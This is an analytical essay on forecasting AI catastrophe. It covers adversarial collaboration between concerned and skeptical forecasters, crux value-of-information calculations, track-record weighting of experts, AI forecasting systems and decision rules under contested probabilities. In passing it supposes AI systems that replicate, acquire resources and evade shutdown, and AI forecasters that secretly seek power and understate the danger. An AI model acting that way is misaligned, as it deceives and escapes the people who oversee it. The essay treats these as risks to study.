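Poor engagement now seems unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides. The concerned group knew that skeptics think extinction would take many separate steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics knew that the concerned group thinks AI is progressing fast, that nobody knows how to align it, and that developers have incentives to be careless.

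The summaries did not match perfectly. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's project overview noticed that the skeptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that human survival requires many things to go right. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptical group, and some participants felt the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

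The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed changed its views more in an hour than these participants did in eight weeks, but members who already knew the arguments well hardly changed theirs. Such people may have less to learn from a debate.

### Questions that could change their minds

If the camps disagree because they expect different things to happen by 2030, their estimates should converge as 2030 approaches. To test this, the participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" and how likely they would then consider existential catastrophe. The organizers inferred how likely participants would consider it after a "no".

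A useful crux has to be reasonably likely to go either way, and the answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a question's value of information, which is how far the answer would move a person's credence on average. In one of their examples, someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. This person sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would move to 28% if it did and 15.7% if it did not. The distance from an old credence p to a new credence q is

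q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This comes to 0.0183 for the move to 28% and 0.0061 for the move to 15.7%. The value of the question is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

0.35 × 0.0183 + 0.65 × 0.0061 = 0.0104

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.5004 to the same person, so the question is worth about 2.1% as much, which is similar to the concerned group's best cruxes. If each participant could choose their own best question, the median value would be 5.3% of the value of knowing for certain in the concerned group and 9.5% in the skeptical group.

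The table gives median answers for some of the questions. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates of existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, skeptical | Catastrophe if yes, concerned | Catastrophe if yes, skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
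| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

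For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If people whose reasoning they trust became more or less worried, participants would probably infer that convincing new evidence had appeared, rather than just follow the crowd. But the median skeptic would not react at all if leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, so the answer to that question would probably leave the groups further apart.

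Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median member of each group would learn nothing from faster US growth. Participants also considered the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. If that happened, ten would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their estimates. Such growth could mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it.

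These answers are unstable. With ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if AI caused two deadly events, the second worse than the first. With an hour, the median was 17%, so the same events went from raising their estimates to lowering them. People also may not know in advance what will change their minds. Concerned participants expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several changed their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI.

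### The question that would help most

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated a second measure, the value of discrimination, to find which questions would bring the camps together. It measures how much closer two people's estimates would be, on average, once both knew the answer to a question. They calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

The best question concerned METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". For the median pair, a skeptic with the pseudonym Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the estimates of catastrophe were:

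| Answer | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. The logarithmic pool of these figures is 22.2%, which gives an expected gap of

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

Resolving the best crux that 22 well-informed people found in two months would narrow the present gap by one point, or 4.6%. The study's own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, gives 5.35%.

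A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael in percentage points. The gap shrinks on average only because they both think a "no" is more likely. This result also depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael's 22.9% is already the weighted average of Yael's two possible future estimates, so Yael should expect almost no convergence. Only someone who thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does should expect the gap to shrink.

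A single question could in principle have closed far more of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk at 1% and 40%, but who both say 90% if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% if it does not. Their whole disagreement is about whether that transformation will happen, so they would nearly agree by 2030. The real pairs were mostly not like this, although the answer to the METR question would close 23% of the gap for one pair. Several cruxes together might also close more of the gap than one. The study cannot show how much more, because nobody asked the participants what they would think if several questions came out the same way.

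This crux is unlikely to reconcile the camps soon. Most of the expected convergence comes from a "no", which is not final until the end of 2030, although a "yes" could come at any time. Partial results would be open to dispute. The question requires all three abilities, so a system that could only copy itself in a laboratory would not count. Participants would interpret even a clear "yes" differently. One skeptic thought the abilities might be present "only barely" and that people would respond by strengthening safeguards. Some concerned participants would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

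Some of the other questions already have partial answers. Three of the five alignment researchers in the table, Christiano, Nanda and Soares, were publicly warning about AI in 2026. Their recent figures are for different outcomes from the study's, but they do not suggest that the concerned camp is starting to worry less. For the skeptics, the equivalent question is what superforecasters will say in 2030.

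AI has progressed faster in mathematics than either group expected. Both groups thought the question about novel problems was unlikely to resolve "yes", and both implied that a "yes" should hardly change their estimates of catastrophe. Yet Christiano gave AI's recent mathematical results as his reason for changing his view. So events that participants didn't consider cruxes in 2023 can still change people's views when they happen.

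### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups were much closer on outcomes other than extinction and permanent collapse. The broadest set of bad outcomes they considered also included AI causing the loss of half the human population or average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Caused by AI before 2100 | Concerned | Skeptical | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
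| Over 60% of humanity dead within five years | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Any of the broader set of bad outcomes | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |

Broadening the outcome narrows the gap between the two camps more than any crux in the study does. Much of the dispute is evidently about whether an AI disaster would be total, but the camps' estimates of the chance that most of humanity dies are still very far apart, at 32% and 1%.

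Over the next thousand years, the gap nearly disappears. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of the broader set of outcomes would happen by 3023, and the median skeptic gave 30%. The concerned group put almost all of this risk before 2100. The skeptics' medians were 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century, and 20% for the remaining eight centuries. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

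The skeptics also expect AI to become powerful. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics said "never". Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might not deploy powerful AI widely. They gave this last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

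The agreement over a thousand years is weak evidence about the year 3023, since nobody has shown they can forecast that far ahead, but it is better evidence of what the skeptics believe. Several of them called the risk worryingly high, though a policymaker who hears "0.12%" might think they consider AI harmless. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

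### What each side treats as normal

Participants on both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The skeptics generally started from the observation that the world changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the fact that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived, and found it extraordinary to suppose that people would be safe alongside something more intelligent.

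Each starting point suggests a different calculation. Suppose extinction requires five independent steps, each with a probability of 50%. The risk is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a probability of 90%. The chance of survival is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the risk is about 41%. Multiplying the probabilities can't show whether extinction or survival is the outcome that needs a long chain of events.

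The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's overview disagreed about how to interpret this difference. One thought that people who predict a break with precedent must explain why it will happen, so their arguments have to be longer. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is a very bad sign.

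The reply has some merit, but the same commenter would have drawn a different conclusion if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%. Most superforecasters already gave such arguments little weight. A general distrust of theory would lead them to reject sound theoretical arguments as well as unsound ones, so their rejection of this one is only moderate evidence against it.

### Other ways to organize a disagreement

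In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This protects them from some of the social pressure of a debate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Of these, 214 completed every round.

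The experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI over a five-year horizon. For 18 of them, they saw more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" harm if organizations and governments took no new measures. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower threshold than in the other studies. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, falling to 12% assuming governments and organizations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

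The experts often agreed on who is most vulnerable to these risks (mainly users and the public) and who is most responsible for dealing with them (governments, regulators, and the developers of general-purpose AI). They disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. A policymaker can therefore get useful advice from such a panel about who should act, even if its members disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

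Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements rather than resolving them, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better. The 2023 results give little reason to expect that it would.

AI systems could make these exercises less work. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes using AI in a collaboration between opposing scientists. For AI takeover, such help might produce better cruxes than 22 people managed in two months. But while researchers who disagree about perception can design and run an experiment, the camps in the takeover debate would still have no decisive experiment they could safely run, even if AI sped up their arguments.

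### What the remaining disagreement is evidence of

The camps may have failed to converge because they began with different priors and learned little that was new. This fits the project fairly well, since participants mostly exchanged arguments and previously published evidence. But the camps also disagree about what counts as evidence. If only their priors differed, they would agree on how much a given finding should multiply the odds of catastrophe. Yet for the median concerned participant, an accepted theoretical solution to alignment would make those odds about a fifteenth of what they would be without one, while for the median skeptic it would not change them.

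Motivated reasoning is another possible explanation. Karger and colleagues think the tournament's result would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians who carefully weighed weak evidence about the distant future. Such people should be open to persuasion because their evidence is weak, and they should treat a well-informed colleague's different estimate as further evidence. The result is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. In the tournament, the people most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

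The first of these patterns has an innocent explanation, because someone who expects danger only from much more capable systems would also give moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The overestimates are more telling because they are mistakes about other people, not AI, though they may only show that worried people mostly talk to one another. The commenter who was unimpressed by long arguments added that AI safety researchers have more at stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. That is a reason to give less weight to their refusal to change their forecasts, but it doesn't show that 0.12% is correct.

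The disagreement may also persist because current evidence cannot settle the question. Many participants on both sides stressed how uncertain their forecasts were, and the best crux they found would close only about 5% of the gap. This explanation fits with the other two, since priors and wishful thinking have the most influence where evidence is weakest.

The organizers' recruitment method made agreement less likely. They looked for people with estimates below 1% or above 10%, although some participants turned out to hold estimates in between. More people with estimates in the middle might have been easier to persuade or better at explaining each side to the other. The organizers found concerned participants partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, so they drew on a network in which concern about AI was common. Each side had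 only eleven people, so a group's median is one person's estimate, and the rankings of many of the cruxes could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that informed people can argue for eight weeks without agreeing, but weak evidence about how most AI researchers would respond to the same process.

The camps' failure to converge rules out the assumption that one has simply not heard the other's case. It is much weaker evidence about the danger itself, because different priors, motivated reasoning and a lack of decisive evidence could all have kept the groups apart whether or not AI is going to cause a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio of their continued disagreement is therefore close to 1, and a policymaker who already knew that the camps were split should hardly change her estimate of the risk when she learns that they stayed split. A large move by either group, for reasons its members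 could explain, would have been stronger evidence.

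## Weighting the camps by track record

So far the policymaker has given each camp a weight of one half, because she had no reason to favor either. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, and enough forecasts about AI can now be checked to provide some. If one camp has been more accurate, she could give it more weight.

### Testing experts before trusting them

Risk analysts weight experts by track record using the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts answer calibration questions as well as the questions the decision maker cares about. Calibration questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the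 time.

An expert who gives 90% ranges for ten calibration questions should miss about once. For a well-calibrated expert, the chance of three or more misses is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. The calibration score is a probability of this kind, so an overconfident expert scores close to zero. (The full version also checks whether the true values fall evenly on both sides of the medians.) An expert could avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score, for informativeness, rewards narrow ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, and combines the rest in a linear pool weighted by their scores.

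In one application, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species had done in the Great Lakes. Their calibration scores ran from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two specialists received any weight. The performance-weighted pool scored 0.93 on the calibration questions, compared with 0.04 for an equally weighted pool. That comparison is biased toward the performance-weighted pool, because the analysts fitted the weights to the same questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report a smaller advantage in predicting single values, where weighting by performance improved on a simpler method by 43% and equal weighting improved on it by 29%.

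Credentials would not have identified the two good forecasters. Across 33 studies, only 87 of 322 established experts had a calibration score above 0.05. Colson and Cooke report that when experts rated one another, their ratings matched experience and publications but not performance.

### What the method would need here

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, therefore recommend calibration questions on the same subject and in exactly the same format as those of interest, and usually at least 15 of them. They see no reason to think skill at one kind of task carries over to another. In the two studies they cite, experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on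 each other.

To apply the model to AI catastrophe, the policymaker would need a long series of possible AI disasters to which both camps had given probabilities in advance, because a single event reveals little about a probability. Suppose one camp gives each disaster a 5% chance and the other gives each 1%. Each disaster that doesn't happen favors the calmer camp by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If the disasters were independent, 56 of them would have to fail to happen before the record favored that camp tenfold.

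Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an example of an ideal subject, which people could measure in principle and can compare with toxicity in other animals. They call the behavior of a god an unsuitable subject, because no field has the relevant expertise or measurements. AI catastrophe is somewhere in between. Researchers can measure what AI systems do in tests, but nobody has measured how often such behavior leads to disaster. The outcome also depends on how governments and companies respond, and Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behavior.

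### The tournament's first results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the nearest thing to a set of calibration questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes an accuracy study published that September. Four of the questions asked about AI's performance on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

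| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

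Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. The AI experts' better record may partly reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

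Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which made the formulas hard to beat. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. On these questions, a policymaker would therefore have gained much more by pooling everyone's forecasts than by picking the most accurate group. The median still did not beat the trend formula.

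The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' short-range accuracy was related to how worried they were about the long term. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

### Forecasts made since then

AI has continued to progress faster than most people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast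 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd had expected more than most, but gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Todd also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many depended on the same trend, so the exact ranking of the groups is less certain than the general finding that they underestimated the pace of progress.

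Some members of the concerned camp erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a very rapid path to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, later raised this estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they did conclude that their predictions had been too aggressive.

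Superforecasters have also changed their minds. LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. A policymaker who gives superforecasters less weight because of their 2022 views may be discounting opinions that many of them have since abandoned.

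### From AI progress to catastrophe

The argument for trusting the concerned camp because of its track record has three parts, each weaker than it looks: the camp foresaw AI progress better, it therefore understands AI better, and the policymaker should therefore trust it about catastrophe.

The results above mostly compare experts with superforecasters, not concerned people with skeptical ones. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, has said the most worried and least worried thirds of the tournament's participants made very similar short-range forecasts. If two camps predict the same thing, the outcome cannot show which is more reliable. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic thought AI was twice as likely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 as the median concerned participant did.

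Understanding AI's abilities does not necessarily help with predicting harm either. Forecasters can often predict a test score by extending a line on a graph, but to forecast a catastrophe they must also judge whether AI systems will seek power, whether developers will notice and how governments will react. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training runs, but he overestimated some of AI's harm to society. AI propaganda surged less than he expected, and the internet did not split into separate ideological networks.

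Nardo also credits such forecasters with predicting misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. That would be a more relevant success than any test score. Measuring it fairly would require collecting both camps' earlier predictions about AI misbehavior, including the ones that failed, and scoring them the same way.

LEAP's results also suggest that people can agree on what AI will be able to do but disagree on whether that is good. Superforecasters expected very capable AI slightly earlier than experts did, yet 70% of them thought it would benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

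Humanity's survival so far hardly favors either camp. If the concerned group's 20% risk were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, it would be about 0.3% a year, and the chance of surviving the first three years would be 99.1%. Under the skeptics' 0.12%, that chance would be over 99.99%. Surviving those three years would therefore raise the skeptics' weight from 50% to only 50.2%. The increase should be even smaller if the concerned group expects most of the danger to come later, from more powerful systems.

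The tournament is the most direct test of whether short-range accuracy is linked to views on catastrophe, and it found correlations near zero. These results do not rule out a link, because 38 questions measure accuracy only roughly and the participants differed little in skill. But inferring the risk of catastrophe from the camps' forecasting records requires evidence of a link, and the tournament provides none.

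### How much a better record is worth

Suppose the concerned camp would have made the experts' forecasts in the table above and the skeptics would have made the superforecasters', an assumption that is generous to the concerned camp. The experts gave the four outcomes about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65. A policymaker who initially gave the concerned camp a 50% chance of being the better judge of AI progress would then raise that to 98%.

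But the four outcomes mostly reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. If she counts them as a single event and uses the ratio of the two groups' averages, 2.5, as the likelihood ratio, she becomes only 71% sure.

She then has to decide how likely it is that the better judge of AI progress is also the better judge of catastrophe for that reason. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the two skills go together, and that otherwise the record on AI progress says nothing about catastrophe. The concerned camp's weight is then

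0.2 × 71.4% + 0.8 × 50% = 54.3%

The table shows what different assumptions do to the pooled estimate, using the camps' 20% and 0.12%.

| Chance that the skills go together | Likelihood ratio of the record | Concerned camp's weight | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 54% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 65 | 60% | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 2.5 | 71% | 14.3% | 5.2% |
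| 100% | 65 | 98% | 19.7% | 18.7% |

The 20% is a guess, but it limits how much any record on AI progress can change the weights. Even if the concerned camp had predicted every test score perfectly, its weight could not exceed 60%. With a likelihood ratio of 2.5, the change in weights affects the estimate far less than the choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool. The estimate would approach the concerned camp's 20% only if she treated related outcomes as independent and assumed that the two skills always go together.

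Faster progress can also raise her estimate more directly. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only possibilities and she raised her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, her estimate for that outcome would rise from 3.6% to 6%. She would be responding to the progress itself, so she would not need to decide whom to trust about it. But if the concerned camp's 20% is high partly because its members expected rapid progress, she would count the same evidence twice by also giving that camp more weight.

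### Why Karger won't choose

Karger discussed whether to trust superforecasters or experts in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). One reason to trust superforecasters is their record of accuracy, though only on short-range questions. A reason to trust experts instead is that, when a technology changes fast, only people working at its frontier may understand what is happening.

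Karger declines to pick one group and resists weighting them to reach a middle figure, because the truth may lie outside the range of both. Hardly any research shows whether people can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. The tournament's samples may also have been skewed. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were not real, and the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to join. Karger recommends checking whether a decision would be the same under either group's figures, and being less confident in it if it would not.

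This is good advice about using the numbers, but policymakers still need weights to choose when the two figures support different decisions. The accuracy data justify roughly equal weights, perhaps tilted slightly toward the experts on questions about what AI will be able to do.

### Could AI forecasters break the tie?

AI forecasting systems might seem ideal referees because they have no careers or reputations to protect. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), most are general models such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides them through a long research process.

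AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this compared improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It largely doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, because the professionals and the AI systems competed in the same season.

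Forecasters answering ordinary questions often have information that they would lack when forecasting an AI catastrophe. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where the current price is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had convincingly beaten the price they were given. No market can price human extinction reliably, because nobody who bet on it could collect.

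Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI published a solution to one. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they were also markedly worse at conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a market crash if a certain party won an election. Policymakers need these forecasts most, because they want to know what would happen if they acted.

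These systems are not neutral on AI takeover either. AI companies build the underlying models and have an interest in how dangerous those models appear. The models were probably also trained on the two camps' published estimates, which is how Kauk explains why 241 of them gave such similar answers. And if the concerned camp is right, an AI system might secretly seek power and could have reason to understate the danger. A reassuring answer would then be likely whether or not the danger was real, so it should hardly lower anyone's estimate of the risk.

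AI forecasters could be more useful on narrower questions whose answers people can check. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with real history. If AI systems learn to predict such effects well, a policymaker could ask them how a proposed safety rule would change the number of serious AI incidents over the next year. She could compare answers from systems built on different companies' models and record which prove accurate.

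## Deciding when the probability is contested

The track records gave the policymaker little reason to favor either camp. If she weights them equally, her estimate is 10.1% with a linear pool or 1.7% with a logarithmic pool. Karger advised checking whether a decision would be the same under either group's figures. The policymaker can do this for any particular measure with a little arithmetic.

### A threshold for action

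Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 200 units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of

0.1 × p × 200 = 20p

The measure saves more than its cost of 1 unit if p is above 5%. She should therefore adopt it if p is 10.1%, since it would save about 2 units, but not if p is 1.7%, since it would save only 0.34 units.

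The threshold falls as the possible loss grows.

| Loss | Threshold | Estimates that justify the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 25% | None |
| 75 units | 13.3% | 20% |
| 200 units | 5% | 10.1% and 20% |
| 1,000 units | 1% | 1.7%, 10.1% and 20% |
| 10,000 units | 0.1% | All of these and the skeptical camp's 0.12% |

The two pools lead to different decisions only if the loss is between about 100 and 590 units. Above about 8,300 units, even a convinced skeptic should adopt the measure. Losses that large are plausible, since a 0.12% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of nearly ten million lives.

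A policymaker could increase her estimate of the loss from an AI takeover by counting everyone who would never be born, until almost any probability justified almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. If the probability needed to justify acting were nearly zero, it would not help her choose, because an opponent could reply that the measure itself has a tiny chance of causing the same loss.

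The assumption that the measure removes a tenth of the risk matters as much as the probability. If it removed only a hundredth, the threshold for a 200-unit loss would be 50%, and neither camp's estimate would be high enough to justify the measure. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that estimates of catastrophe don't show how much a measure would reduce the risk. If humanity were sure to deflect any large asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing. It is hard to say what the risk from AI would be without safety work, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

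### A range instead of a number

An imprecise credence is a range or set of probabilities used in place of a single number. A policymaker who doesn't want to choose between the pools could say that her credence runs from 0.12% to 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the standard rule for learning from evidence: update every probability in the set. A finding that is four times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not would move her range to between 0.48% and 50%. The ends are as far apart in log-odds as before, so evidence that both camps interpret the same way shifts the range without narrowing it.

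She still needs a rule for acting on the range. The table shows her expected loss, in units, if the catastrophe would cost 200.

| Choice | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.24 | 40 |
| Adopt the measure | 1.22 | 37 |

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several decision rules on a numerical example. One rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. It permits both of the policymaker's options, so it doesn't help her choose between them.

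Maxmin expected utility is more decisive. Under this rule, the policymaker chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. The worst expected loss is 37 units if she adopts the measure and 40 if she does nothing, so she adopts it.

The trouble with this rule is that the most worried expert's estimate determines the decision, however many colleagues give lower ones. With 20% as the highest estimate, the policymaker would pay up to 4 units for the measure. Her limit would rise to 11 if she admitted the most worried participant in the 2023 debate, at 55%, and to 20 if she admitted Yampolskiy, at 99.99%. Under the linear pool of the two camps, it would be only 2. The rule therefore leads people to argue about who counts as an expert instead of about the risk, and it rewards those who exaggerate.

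The rule doesn't even reliably favor caution. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Suppose the policymaker also considers an expert who thinks her measure would add two percentage points to the risk in some unexpected way. The worst expected loss from adopting it becomes 1 + 36 + 4 = 41 units, and under the same rule she should now do nothing.

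A second rule takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best expected results. With equal weights, doing nothing scores (40 + 0.24)/2 = 20.1 and adopting the measure scores 19.1, so she adopts it, as she would whenever the worst case gets more than about 25% of the weight. In this example, the rule is equivalent to a linear pool that gives the concerned camp the same weight as the worst case. But the weight now expresses how cautious she is, so evidence about the camps' accuracy couldn't show that she had chosen it badly. She would also still ignore everyone between the extremes, even if most experts said 3%.

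Smooth ambiguity aversion takes all the opinions into account. (Ambiguity here means not knowing the probabilities.) She gives each probability a weight, works out the expected loss under each, and penalizes large expected losses more than in proportion, for instance by squaring them, before she averages. Suppose she gives the concerned camp a weight of only 20%. Her average probability is then 4.1%, below the 5% threshold, so ordinary expected utility tells her to do nothing. With squaring, the scores are

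do nothing: 0.2 × 40² + 0.8 × 0.24² = 320

adopt: 0.2 × 37² + 0.8 × 1.22² = 275

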